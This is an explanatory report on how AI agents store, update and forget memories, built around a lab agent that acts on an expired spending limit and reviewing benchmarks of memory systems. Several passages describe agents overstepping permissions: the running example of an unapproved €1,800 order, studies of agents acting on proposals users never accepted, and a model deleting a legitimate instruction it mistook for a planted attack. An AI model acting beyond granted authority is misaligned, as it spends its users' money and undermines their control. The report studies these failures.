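The finer division is useful because these memories go out of date in different ways. A correct record of an event stays correct. A fact can stop being true on a particular date, and a preference lasts until the person changes their mind. A procedure can fail after a software update that nobody mentioned to the agent. The March note, "approval limit now €2,000", recorded an event as if it were a lasting fact, and it was no longer true in May. A note saying "In March, the manager raised the limit for one grant until the end of April" would still have been true.

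### From a message to an action

Information passes through five steps before it affects what an agent does. With the approval limit, they went like this:

1. Observe: the agent reads the manager's message about the grant.
2. Write: it turns the message into a note, and leaves out the grant and the end date.
3. Organise: the memory system compares the note with what it already holds. It could link the note to the €500 rule, replace the rule or leave both in place.
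4. Retrieve: in May, the system searches for notes relevant to a purchase and puts this one in the context window.
5. Act: the agent places the order without asking.

Hu and colleagues write the three middle steps as functions:

M′ = F(Mₜ, φₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = E(M′)

mₜ = R(Mₜ, oₜ, Q)

Here Mₜ is everything in memory at step t, and φₜ is new material such as a message or a tool's output. F forms new memories from that material, and E reorganises the result. R selects the memories mₜ that the policy π uses to choose an action.

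Some agents retrieve memories only at the start of a task, which saves computation. But such an agent might never retrieve the spending rules if it starts a session by repairing code and ends it by buying a software licence.

### A retrieval rule from 2023

An agent with thousands of notes needs a rule for choosing among them. One influential rule comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues built a simulated town and used ChatGPT to run its inhabitants. Each inhabitant had a long list of memories, and the system scored every memory on the list:

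score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

Recency is 0.995ʰ, where h is the number of game hours since the system last retrieved the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives when it stores the memory. For example, cleaning a room got a 2 and asking someone on a date got an 8. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the memory and the current situation, the same comparison of directions that researchers use to score probes. The system rescales each score to run from 0 for the lowest memory to 1 for the highest, then adds the three, each with a weight (α) of 1.

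Suppose that in May the sediment group's agent used this rule to decide whether an order needed approval, and its memory held only three notes. The numbers are invented, and each arrow points to the rescaled value.

| Note | Hours since last retrieved | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Orders above €500 need the manager's approval" | 720 | 0.03 → 0 | 8 → 1 | 0.80 → 1 | 2.00 |
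| "Approval limit now €2,000" | 120 | 0.55 → 0.54 | 7 → 0.80 | 0.78 → 0.97 | 2.31 |
| "The postdoc wants meetings after 10 a.m." | 2 | 0.99 → 1 | 3 → 0 | 0.20 → 0 | 1.00 |

If only one note fits, the retrieval rule returns the outdated limit because the agent used that note more recently, even though the €500 note is slightly more important and relevant. Each retrieval also resets a note's recency, so an outdated note that is retrieved once is more likely to be retrieved again. If two notes fit, the agent gets both limits with no indication of which one applies.

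The town's inhabitants also drew conclusions from their memories, a step the paper calls reflection. When the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the model generated three questions from the 100 latest memories. It then retrieved memories relevant to each question and wrote conclusions that cited the supporting memories. Without reflection, an inhabitant called Klaus chose to spend an hour with the neighbour he met most often, though they barely knew each other, whereas with reflection he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research. The conclusions went into the same list as the observations, so a mistaken conclusion could also influence later decisions.

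According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most memory systems based on retrieval still use this kind of score.

### An address that changes in March

Suppose the sediment group moves in March, and the postdoc tells the agent that deliveries now go to 20 Harbour Road. The agent can add the new address to its notes, overwrite the old one, or keep the old one but mark it as retired. In May, someone asks two questions.

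| Method | What the memory holds | "Where should today's order go?" | "Where did February's order go?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append | Both addresses, with equal status | Either address, or both | Either address, or both |
| Overwrite | Harbour Road | Harbour Road | Harbour Road, which is wrong, or no answer |
| Retire | Mill Lane until March, Harbour Road since | Harbour Road | Mill Lane |

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested what happens when new facts are added to memory and the old ones are kept. It used 468 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rides for. A similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the questions. The old and new versions both name the cyclist, so they match the question about equally well.

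One remedy is to take the two best matches and put the newer one first. This raised the share of searches that ranked the current version first from 46% to 93%. But when Murshed gave the five best matches, without dates, to a small language model, its accuracy fell from 56% before the reordering to 33% after it. A second model's accuracy rose slightly, from 61% to 68%. The outdated versions were still among the five matches, and neither model could identify the latest statement. When Murshed added the year to each statement, both models answered about 95% of questions correctly. Appending can therefore work well if every note has a reliable date and the agent can see it.

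Overwriting removes the contradiction, but only if the system recognises that two statements are about the same fact. In Murshed's tests, a method that looked for exact names put the current version first 97% of the time when every statement used the full name. This fell to 17% when later statements used short forms, such as a surname. The sediment group's memory could likewise hold "the lab's delivery address" and "where parcels go" as two separate facts, and only one would change in March. Overwriting also deletes the old address, which the group would need if a supplier asked about a missing parcel from February.

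*LEDGER*, a system by Islam, Shuvo and colleagues (2026), retires old values instead. A language model picks out facts from messages, tool results and documents, and fixed rules then decide what to do with each one:

- If the fact is new and its source is reliable enough, the system opens an entry.
- If the fact repeats the current value, the system adds the source to that entry's provenance.
- If it gives a different value and the source is at least as trusted as the current one, the system closes the old entry and opens a new one.
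- If it gives a different value and the source is less trusted, the system sets it aside for audit and never retrieves it.
- If it is only the agent's own guess and no value exists yet, the system holds it until a better source confirms it.

Each entry covers an interval, so a question about February returns the address whose interval includes February. Ranking sources also helps. In April, the agent might open an old order form with the Mill Lane address. A system that always used the last address it read would go back to Mill Lane, but *LEDGER* ranks documents below users and would keep Harbour Road. However, it would also reject a correct new form that contradicted something a user had said months earlier.

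Some systems record two sets of dates, one for when a fact was true and one for when the system learned it. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) describes this design in Graphiti, the software behind a commercial memory service called Zep. If the group left Mill Lane on 10 March but told the agent on the 14th, a parcel sent there on the 12th would go to the wrong address, and the two sets of dates would show that the agent could not have known. *LEDGER* keeps only one set and would date the move to the 14th.

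Marking a fact as outdated doesn't help if the search ignores the label. In a smaller test by Murshed, Graphiti marked 157 of 179 outdated facts as no longer valid, but its default search didn't use these labels and ranked the current version first only 35% of the time. When Murshed made the search prefer facts that were still valid, the figure rose to 83%.

Databases have long kept and labelled old records, but *MoM* (2026) gives three reasons why this is harder for agents. A database has fixed field names, while an agent has to work out from ordinary language which fact a sentence is about. The language model that writes the memories makes mistakes. The agent that reads them has limited space and cannot scan the whole store. *MEMOIR* (2026) addresses the mistakes by asking three judges, each with a differently worded prompt, whether a new statement replaces an old one. If at least two agree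 that it does, the system retires the old statement but keeps it in case the judges were wrong.

The approval limit is harder to keep current than the address because nobody sent a message when the exception ended. *LEDGER* closes an entry only when a new value replaces it, and it does not read dates in the text, so it would still have given €2,000 as the limit in May.

### Agents that manage their own memory

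*Generative Agents* used fixed rules for when to reflect and what to retrieve. MemGPT, also from 2023, left most such decisions to the model. Packer and colleagues borrowed the idea of virtual memory from operating systems, which move data between a computer's fast memory and its disk so that programs seem to have more memory than they do. In MemGPT, the context window serves as the fast memory and holds fixed instructions, a block of key facts that the model can rewrite, and a queue of recent messages. A database of all past messages and a store for longer notes are kept outside the context window.

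When the text reaches, for example, 70% of the window's capacity, the system warns the model, which can then call functions to save whatever it selects as important. When the window is full, the system replaces perhaps half of the messages with a summary. The model can still search for the originals, but it may not do so because nothing in the window indicates that the missing fact exists. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls this failure "memory blindness".

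*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) recounts how MemGPT developed into Letta, a platform for agents with long-term memory. Letta now tests how well different models manage their own memory files. In one test, an agent's memory already contained three dated corrections about office orders when another complaint arrived. Claude Fable 5 worked out a general rule from them, while GPT-5.6 Luna added a fourth dated correction. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 deleted a legitimate standing instruction because it mistook the instruction for an attack planted in its memory. Letta sells agent software and keeps the tests private, so these examples are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it does.

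Researchers can also train a model to decide what to store. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes several such projects. In Mem-α, a model reads information in pieces, chooses what to save, and earns a reward for correctly answering later questions about the whole. Memory-as-Action treats each edit to the context window as an action and trains the model on whether the task succeeds. Context-Folding trains an agent to handle part of a task separately and then keep only a short summary of that part. All three methods teach a model to keep what was useful in training. If few training tasks depended on when a permission ended, the model might learn to leave out end dates.

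### A second agent that gives reminders

Saving and finding information may not be enough, because agents also fail to use information that is already in the context window. An agent can read a requirement at the start of a task and break it an hour later while fixing an unrelated bug. Wu and colleagues at Meta call this "behavioral state decay". In July 2026 they proposed a separate memory agent that monitors the working agent and reminds it of information when it needs it.

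The memory agent reads the task and the last eight messages, then updates a store with three parts: private notes on progress, facts about the task, and a record of what the working agent has tried and what happened. It then either writes a short reminder for the working agent's next step or writes nothing. In one simulated airline conversation, a customer claimed to have Gold status, but the airline's records listed them as a regular member. The working agent paid compensation based on the customer's claim when it had no memory agent, but with one it received a reminder to go by the records.

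Wu and colleagues tested the method on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Claude Opus 4.6 was the memory agent throughout.

| Test | Working agent | Success alone | Success with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (85 tasks) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6% | 45.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (85 tasks) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.5% | 45.9% |
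| τ²-Bench (278 conversations) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| τ²-Bench (278 conversations) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.2% | 68.7% |

The gains for Opus 4.6 are small, only two tasks on Terminal-Bench. Sonnet 4.5 gained more, but it also had help from a stronger model, which may explain part of the improvement. A comparison on τ²-Bench supports this explanation. Sonnet succeeded in 60.8% of conversations when the memory agent had no store and gave advice based on recent messages, and in 61.2% when the agent had the store, a difference of one conversation. The store's benefit appears larger if the three industries count equally (64.3% with it, 61.0% without), but that result depends heavily on 50 airline conversations.

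Choosing what to mention seems to matter more. When the working agent received the entire store at every step, it succeeded in only 58.6% of conversations. All these tests covered single tasks, so they do not show how well the method would work with six months of notes.

Reminding the agent at every step also adds the cost of running a second model. Wu and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, to write the reminders. Before training, its reminders made the working agent slightly worse. After training, they raised a larger Qwen model's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 37.6% to 41.1%, or about three more tasks.

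### Memory in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes, which the model wrote mainly when a user told it to remember something. A year later, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company added a background process that writes memories from past chats. A more capable version, which began to reach users in June 2026, revises memories as time passes, so a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that the user went there in July 2026. The sediment group's March note needed this kind of update, but the process could have made it only if the memory or the old chats still contained the end date. Depending on the user's plan and region, ChatGPT can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

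Google's Gemini also relies on its users' existing data. According to Google, the assistant checks whether each request would benefit from the user's instructions, past chats or connected apps, which include Gmail, Calendar, Drive and Photos. This avoids some copying, but Google warns that a change to the data in a connected app may take days to affect Gemini's answers.

Claude used to summarise a user's chats every 24 hours. Since August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, it has saved short files on individual topics during the conversation. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation starts with the new date. Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office tasks, uses the same files when it runs in the cloud. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* adds that each project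 has its own memory, and that on paid plans Claude can search old chats for details the files leave out.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses two sets of text files to carry information between sessions. People write instructions in files called CLAUDE.md, and Claude keeps its own notes on corrections and discoveries in what Anthropic calls auto memory. According to Anthropic, the program loads the main instruction files and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of Claude's notes at the start of each session. The company advises keeping each instruction file under 200 lines because Claude follows longer ones less reliably.

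Anthropic also warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between two contradictory instructions. If the sediment group's file gave both €500 and €2,000 as the approval limit, the agent might apply either. Even a file with only the correct limit would guide the agent but not guarantee that it complied. For rules that must hold whatever the model decides, the company recommends a hook, a small program that runs before the agent uses a tool and can block the action.

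## How well does agent memory work in long, changing projects?

Researchers usually measure agent memory by giving a system a record of past conversations and asking questions about it. The two best-known tests, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, both date from 2024. LoCoMo uses chats between two people, while LongMemEval uses chats between a person and an assistant. LongMemEval also includes some facts that change and some questions that the chats don't answer, to which the system should reply that it doesn't know.

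*Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes current memory systems as close to the ceiling on such tests. But even a score above 90% is weak evidence of how well a system would handle six months of work for the sediment group. A LoCoMo history averages only about 16,000 tokens, according to *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), so a current model can read all of it at once. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) found in *From Recall to Forgetting* that 94% of LoCoMo's questions and 85% of LongMemEval's need evidence from at most two sessions. Islam and colleagues add that neither test checks whether the evidence behind an answer was current, came from a trusted source or should have been deleted. Both tests also require systems only to answer questions, not to act on the answers.

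Small errors also compound over a long job. If a job depends on seven remembered facts and the agent has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, it gets all seven right only 48% of the time.

Many of the highest scores come from companies that sell memory systems. These companies compete on recall tests, as Mishra and Mishra (2026) note in *When Does Memory Help?*. Scores can also go out of date. Murshed found that, between two releases, one such product, Mem0, lost the step that decides whether a new fact replaces an old one. Rankings therefore need to include the version of each product tested.

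Newer benchmarks test other abilities, with very different results.

| Ability | When the sediment group's agent needs it | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling one stable fact | Giving a supplier the delivery address | Largely solved |
| Searching a very long history | Finding out how somebody fixed a similar crash in February | Improving |
| Reusing knowledge of a workplace | Ordering supplies without relearning the purchasing system | Improving |
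| Acting on a retrieved fact | Applying the current approval limit to an order | Improving |
| Combining many changing facts | Working out how much of a grant is left | Weak |
| Noticing unannounced changes | Dropping a procedure that no longer works | Weak |
| Tracking what people agreed to | Knowing that an exception covers only one grant | Weak |

### Linked tasks in MemoryArena

MemoryArena, the benchmark that He and colleagues introduced in February 2026, tests whether memory helps an agent finish a job. Each of its 701 tasks consists of linked subtasks, about seven on average, and the agent does each one in a separate session. The tasks come from four domains:

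- Shopping: the agent buys six products that must fit together, such as a television and a stand of the right size.
- Group travel: it plans a trip for one person, then adds five to eight others with requests such as having dinner with Rebecca on the second day.
- Web search: it looks for an answer that meets a growing list of conditions.
- Formal reasoning: it works through a chain of results from a maths or physics paper, in which later results depend on earlier ones.

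The researchers tested 13 set-ups. Four models received the full history of earlier sessions as text. In the other nine, GPT-5-mini worked with a memory product or a search system. These are the shares of whole tasks that some of them completed:

| GPT-5-mini with | Shopping | Group travel | Web search | Maths | Physics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 1% | 0% | 6% | 21% | 50% | 16% |
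| Letta | 0% | 0% | 16% | 11% | 45% | 14% |
| Mem0 | 0% | 0% | 24% | 18% | 25% | 13% |
| Keyword search | 0% | 0% | 28% | 18% | 40% | 17% |
| Embedding search | 0% | 0% | 23% | 25% | 50% | 20% |

Averages across all 13 ranged from 9% to 20%. None of the five memory products beat the plain full history on average. Memory and search helped most on web searches, where one subtask's record can exceed 120,000 tokens and the full history becomes too long to use well.

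Many agents did part of the work correctly. Given the full history, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 79% of the individual purchases but only 12% of the six-item sets. Forgetting is not the only cause of failure, because every set-up scored zero on group travel, even those that gave the model the full history. Each traveller's plan has 30 slots, and one wrong slot is enough to fail. The models date from 2025, so the scores are better evidence that recall tests overstate usefulness than of what agents can do now.

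### What agents fail to write down

One reason for the gap is that recall depends on what the agent saved. *DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 models. When given the relevant notes, the models answered 79% to 96% of questions correctly. When each model had to write, update and search its own notes, the average fell to 48% for open-weight models and 57% for proprietary ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 96% to 70%.

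Much information was lost at the first step. Sol saved only 13% of the items on a human-checked list of what was worth remembering from each session, and no model saved more than 24%. Sol still answered 70% of the questions, so many of the missing items can't have mattered much for those questions. But an agent has to decide what to save before it knows what anyone will ask, as the sediment group's agent did when it left the end date out of its March note.

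### Recalling a fact and acting on it

Mishra and Mishra built a benchmark, MERIT, that scores what an agent does with a remembered fact. In one kind of task, a customer agrees to a partial refund in one session, changes the amount in another and asks for the money in a third. The agent succeeds only if it refunds the latest amount. Other tasks involve repairing computer systems and managing a personal calendar.

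Agents without memory failed all the tasks that depended on earlier sessions. When a task needed one fact that had not changed, every type of memory raised the success rate, to between 55% and 100%. Agents that used embedding search had more trouble with facts that had changed, because the search returned old and new values together. GPT-4.1 mini had the latest value in its context in 55 cases but acted on it in only 30. The true number is probably somewhat higher than 30, because the automatic check missed some cases in which the agent wrote the value in a different format.

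Newer models do better, but their results still depend on the memory design. In customer service tasks where facts had changed, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 75% of the time with embedding search and every time with a memory that kept only current values.

Even with complete transcripts, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on only 75% of the tasks with changed refunds. It often quoted the right amount but asked for a supervisor's confirmation instead of paying, because the only evidence for the change was its own earlier messages repeating what the customer had said. The benchmark counts this as a failure, but holding back can be sensible, and a company that worries about fraud might prefer it. A similar request for confirmation would have prevented the sediment group's €1,800 mistake in May.

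### Proposals that nobody accepted

An agent can also remember a conversation accurately but misjudge what that conversation permits it to do. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an assistant offers to turn down all future sales pitches. If the user agrees, the assistant should turn down a pitch that arrives weeks later. If the user changes the subject instead, the assistant should ask the user when the pitch arrives.

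The researchers tested pairs like this with four small, fast models and several memory systems, and counted a pair as passed only if the agent handled both versions correctly. An agent that chose at random between acting and asking would pass about 25% of the pairs, but no combination of model and memory system passed more than 23%. The memory system MemOS, running with a Qwen model, correctly answered 75% of LongMemEval's questions about changed facts but passed only 11% of these pairs.

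Another set of pairs is even closer to the March exception. In these pairs, the user accepts a proposal for only one kind of situation, and the agent has to act in that situation and ask in others. The best result was 43%, from a DeepSeek model that received the full conversation history. An agent can therefore overstep a permission even when it has the exact terms.

Some models did better when each proposal had a label showing whether it had been accepted. DeepSeek's score on the first kind of pair rose from 7% with the proposals alone to 41% with the labels. A Gemini model stayed near zero, so better records will not be enough for every model. Larger models might do better, but the test did not include them.

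### Memora and the cost of outdated memories

Many tests check only whether an answer contains the right information. An answer that recommends both a restaurant the user likes and one they have sworn off can still get full marks. Memora, which Uddin and colleagues released in April 2026, deducts points for outdated information. Its score for one question is

FAMA = max(0, P − λ(1 − F))

FAMA stands for forgetting-aware memory accuracy. P is the share of required current facts that the answer includes, and F is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out. The weight λ is the proportion of the question's criteria that concern outdated facts. If an answer should include four current facts and leave out two outdated ones, λ is 2/6, or 1/3. An answer that includes three of the current facts and one of the outdated ones scores 0.75 − (1/3 × 0.5), or about 0.58. Without the deduction for the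 outdated fact, it would score 0.75.

The benchmark simulates ten professionals who talk to an assistant for a week, a month or three months. A typical question at three months requires information from 28 sessions, with about 15 updates or deletions. The questions cover remembering (such as listing a project's current objectives), recommending (such as suggesting a film) and reasoning (such as working out what remains of a budget). The table gives scores out of 100 for four models without a memory system and for six memory systems.

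| System | Remembering, 1 week | Remembering, 1 month | Remembering, 3 months | Recommending, 3 months | Reasoning, 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 26.1 | 21.1 | 19.2 | 48.9 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 21.3 | 44.0 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 20.4 | 21.4 | 17.3 | 52.6 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.3 | 19.9 | 23.4 | 53.4 | 1.0 |
| A-Mem | 71.8 | 41.9 | 40.8 | 35.0 | 5.0 |
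| LangMem | 71.2 | 42.0 | 39.1 | 33.9 | 11.0 |
| Mem0 | 40.4 | 21.1 | 19.9 | 38.5 | 2.0 |
| MemoBase | 43.6 | 20.1 | 15.2 | 45.6 | 1.0 |
| MemoryOS | 51.8 | 29.8 | 25.1 | 44.0 | 5.5 |
| Nemori | 65.1 | 44.1 | 33.8 | 41.7 | 6.5 |

After a week, memory systems were much better at remembering, but all of them lost a large part of that score by three months. They also used more outdated information as their stores grew. Across the three tasks, which total 300 points, the average deduction for outdated facts rose from about 18 points after a week to 29 after three months. The deduction fell for models without a memory system, because older conversations no longer fit in the context window and the models could not repeat outdated facts from them.

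The researchers examined 75 wrong answers by hand. Outdated preferences caused 16 of the 25 bad recommendations. For instance, a system suggested a historical biography to someone who had moved on to contemporary fiction. All 25 reasoning errors involved missing information. A system that retrieved only some of a user's expenses would say the user was "within budget" without giving the remaining amount.

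Genies' *When Memory Spans Months* reports on the same benchmark, which the company developed with university researchers. The post states that even the strongest systems score only in the low 20s on remembering at three months. That matches the scores of models without a memory system, but A-Mem and LangMem scored about 40. Genies also tried newer models on one of the ten simulated people, though a stronger model helps little if it cannot read most of the history. Claude Fable 5 scored between 22 and 25 on remembering at three months, and it was the only new model to score above zero on reasoning, which it did in two of its six runs.

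Memora's scores are probably lower than a real user would see, because each simulated person has about 22 conversations a day and all six memory systems used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, to write their answers. Both conditions applied throughout, so neither explains why scores fell so much between a week and three months.

### When memory is worse than none

An outdated memory can do more harm than a missing one. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, August 2026) compared agents with different kinds of memory on 50 series of 160 tasks each, in which the right tool changed without warning. For each task, the agent chose a tool, learned whether it had worked and updated its memory. While the same tool kept working, an append-only memory, which keeps every record active, did well.

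Then the researchers reversed which tool worked. The tasks looked the same as before, so the agent with append-only memory kept retrieving its old successes and choosing the tool that no longer worked. It succeeded 21% of the time in this phase, compared with 31% for the agent with no memory. The agent with no memory had no past successes to retrieve, so it sometimes chose the tool that now worked.

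An agent that kept only its latest successful record also scored 21%. It replaced a record only after something else succeeded, but the old record kept it from trying anything else. The researchers' own method, TEPA, withdraws a record after repeated failures. It scored 95%, with most of its errors in the first few tasks after the reversal.

Zhou and colleagues express the condition for harm as

ξη > b

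Here ξ (xi) is the chance that the agent retrieves an outdated record, η (eta) is the chance that it then follows the record, and b is the benefit of the memories that are still correct. If an agent retrieves an outdated record in 80% of tasks and follows it half the time, its success rate falls by 40 percentage points. If its correct memories add only 30 points, it would do better with no memory.

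The agent in these experiments was a simple program with fixed rules, not a language model. The result shows how memory can become harmful, but not how often it does in real agents, which might detect that a tool has stopped working and try another.

Language models are vulnerable to outdated facts too, some much more than others. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a 74-question test in which the model always saw the current fact and was told the order of events. Qwen2.5 answered all 74 questions correctly when the other memories were unrelated, but only 33 when an obsolete version of the fact replaced one of them. The newer Qwen3 fell from 74 to 65. In one example, the current memory attributed *The Marriage of Figaro* to Thomas Kyd and the obsolete one to its real author, Pierre Beaumarchais. The model's general knowledge may therefore have made the obsolete answer more likely.

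Correcting a fact may also leave behind conclusions that the agent drew from it. The sediment group could restore the €500 limit and still have a note that routine orders of €1,800 need no approval. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) tested this problem. Accuracy was 91% when the researchers corrected only the original fact, and almost 100% when they also removed the outdated conclusion.

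An agent could check the source of a note before relying on it, but checking takes time and money. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) examines models that can check only a few of their stored notes. The models often relied on a restriction that a later record had withdrawn, even though a link to the evidence was available. Rules for choosing which notes to check made their decisions accurate again.

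Memory can still help after a project changes. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) reports a test in which agents answered questions from a database whose structure changed partway through. An agent that learned from its past work had a cumulative score of 0.49 at the change and 0.50 at the end. One that also queried the database to refresh its notes finished at 0.57, and one with no memory finished at 0.22. Enough of the old knowledge most likely remained useful to outweigh the outdated part.

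### Learning how a workplace works

A human colleague who has worked somewhere for six months knows where things are, how to do routine jobs and which problems keep coming back. *LongMemEval-V2*, published in May 2026, tests whether memory systems can extract such knowledge from the records of agents that use websites. Its 451 questions cover five abilities:

- recalling what pages contain
- tracking how actions change them
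- knowing the steps of common tasks
- knowing recurring problems, or "gotchas"
- recognising when a question rests on a false assumption

The longest histories contain about 115 million tokens, more than 7,000 times as many as a typical LoCoMo conversation.

The best method stores the records as files and has a coding agent search them. It answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for the best standard search method, but it is slow, taking about two minutes per question. Questions about recurring problems were the hardest, and no method got more than 59% of them right. Even a coding agent given exactly the right records got only 52%, so storage was not the only obstacle.

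Once written, a note about such a problem can be very effective. In an experiment from *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026), a project had two interchangeable login modules, and nothing in the code showed which one the team had decided to use. Both a frontier model and a smaller one chose the wrong module in all five attempts without a note of the decision, and never did with the note. A more capable model still needs the note here, because it cannot infer the decision from the code.

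### Unannounced changes and the newest models

The best evidence on current models comes from ReScopeBench, introduced in *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, November 2026). It has 352 tasks in 18 simulated workplaces, including a cinema booking system and a medical appointments desk. An agent does between 16 and 32 tasks in each workplace and can save notes as it goes. At one to three points, the researchers change something, such as where to find a resource or who may approve an action, without announcing it.

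Huang and colleagues tested 20 models with and without memory between tasks. They also checked the saved notes after each task, because an agent can finish a job and still leave an error for the next session. For instance, it might deliver a file to a folder's new location but keep the old location in its notes, or rewrite the whole note and lose delivery rules that still apply. All figures in the table are out of 100.

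| Model | Average task score without memory | Average task score with memory | Task score just after a change | Required updates in its notes after that task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25.9 | 81.1 | 50.4 | 37.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.9 | 77.5 | 42.1 | 29.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.9 | 75.0 | 46.8 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.1 | 62.5 | 38.2 | 29.1 |

Memory roughly tripled these models' scores. The benchmark limits how much agents can search, and the benefit would be smaller if they could look everything up again. Even just after a change, the models scored well above their averages without memory. The tasks differ, so this is a rough comparison, but it suggests that the loss from outdated notes in the TEPA experiment is not typical of capable models.

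Keeping notes current is much harder. After the first task affected by a change, no model had recorded more than 38% of the required updates, partly because one task may not reveal everything that changed. To distinguish poor updating from facts the agent had never learned, the researchers followed 487 cases in which an agent's notes had been correct before the change. The notes contained 21% of the replacement information after the first affected task and 65% after the fourth. Over the same period, they kept about 90% of the information that was still valid.

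The type of change also affected how quickly agents recovered. When resources had been moved or renamed, the benefit of memory was almost back to its previous level by the fourth task. When an operation needed a different tool, the benefit was still about nine points lower. Agents usually took more steps just after a change, but they did not always revise their notes. GPT-5.5 did more work on the first affected task than on the ones before it, yet tried to edit its memory slightly less often.

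## Can people see, correct and erase what an agent remembers?

Agents often leave outdated notes in their memory, so people have to find and correct them. The sediment group would need to find the note "approval limit now €2,000", correct it, and work out what the agent had already done because of it. The major assistants let users view and edit at least some of what they remember, but rarely show where a memory came from, what the system has derived from it, or which actions relied on it.

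### Six questions about a spending permission

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviews 435 works on agents whose behaviour depends on what they have stored, and proposes six questions to ask about any stored item. Here are the answers for the manager's March exception to the approval limit.

| Question | Answer for the March exception | Risk if the record leaves it out |
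|---|---|---|
| Authority: what permits this item to influence an action? | The lab manager's message | Anybody's claim about the limit could count as permission |
| Scope: which people, tasks, tools and dates does it cover? | Orders on one grant, until the end of April | The agent applies it to every order |
| Mutability: how can it change or lapse? | It lapses by itself, and only the manager can renew it | It stays in force until somebody notices |
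| Provenance: where did it come from, and how has it changed? | The manager's message, which the agent shortened | Nobody can check the note against the original |
| Recoverability: can people undo what it led to? | Yes, with a list of the orders that relied on it | Nobody can tell which orders to review |
| Actionability: what kind of item is it? | A permission to spend money | The agent treats it like a preference for late meetings |

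The survey combines the answers into one record:

s = ⟨v, a, c, m, p, r, k, τ⟩

Here v is the content, the next six letters stand for the answers in the order of the table, and τ is a timestamp. Most memory systems explicitly store only v, as the sediment group's agent did. Ding and colleagues argue for stronger safeguards on items that can do more. For example, a wrong permission can let an agent spend money, whereas a wrong fact may mislead it.

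They also set out five rules, called invariants, that should hold whatever the agent does with an item:

- Authority monotonicity: an item can influence an action only while a current permission covers it. A permission can shrink over time but cannot grow back without approval.
- Scope non-expansion: copying, summarising or retrieving an item never makes it available for more people or purposes.
- Deletion propagation: deleting an item also removes it from summaries, search indexes and everything else made from it.
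- Provenance preservation: a shortened version keeps enough of its history for somebody to check and correct it.
- Rollback traceability: every action keeps a link to the items that justified it.

The agent's March note broke two of these rules by widening the exception's scope and losing its provenance. In May, the agent broke the rule on authority by acting on an expired permission. An agent that forgets everything between sessions follows all five rules automatically, but it is of little use on a six-month project.

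### Update, forget, audit and rollback

The survey divides the life of a stored item into two paths. The forward path runs from observing something to acting on it, and includes a check before a new note takes effect. The return path begins once people know how an action turned out. After the May order, its four steps would be:

1. Update: the manager restates the €500 limit. The system retires the €2,000 note and re-examines anything based on it, such as a note that routine orders of €1,800 need no approval.
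2. Forget: if the manager wants the old note erased, the system removes it and all its copies.
3. Audit: somebody reconstructs which notes led to the order.
4. Rollback: the group cancels or returns the order, and reviews any others that relied on the same note.

Research has concentrated on how agents write and retrieve memories. Of the 435 works, 269 deal with retrieval and 200 with writing, compared with 127 for updating, 88 for auditing, 66 for forgetting and only 27 for rollback. These are rough counts from one team's collection, but the team ran 15 extra rounds of searches for work on topics such as permissions, deletion and rollback, so it probably did not miss a large literature.

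The 27 works on rollback cover three different things: restoring an earlier note, reversing a half-finished task and undoing an effect on the outside world. The last is the hardest because changing the agent's memory cannot, for example, reverse a payment.

Rollback can also cause new errors. Suppose the agent crashes just after placing an order, and an engineer restores it from a copy saved a minute earlier. The restored agent has no record of the order, so it sends a slightly different request and the supplier ships everything twice. The survey cites Zheng and colleagues, who propose recording irreversible actions so that a restored agent reuses the recorded result instead of sending the request again.

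One objection is that researchers neglect these steps because most agents don't need them. A user can just overwrite an incorrect meeting preference, and an agent that serves one trusted person may not need detailed permissions. Ding and colleagues accept this for disposable information. Their argument applies to items that an agent both keeps and uses for consequential actions, which would include the group's spending limit but not the postdoc's wish to avoid early meetings.

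### How a deleted fact survives

Suppose the postdoc tells the agent in February about a hospital appointment every Thursday. The agent saves the message, mentions the appointments in its monthly summary, and makes a rule not to schedule meetings on Thursdays. In April, the postdoc asks it to forget about the hospital.

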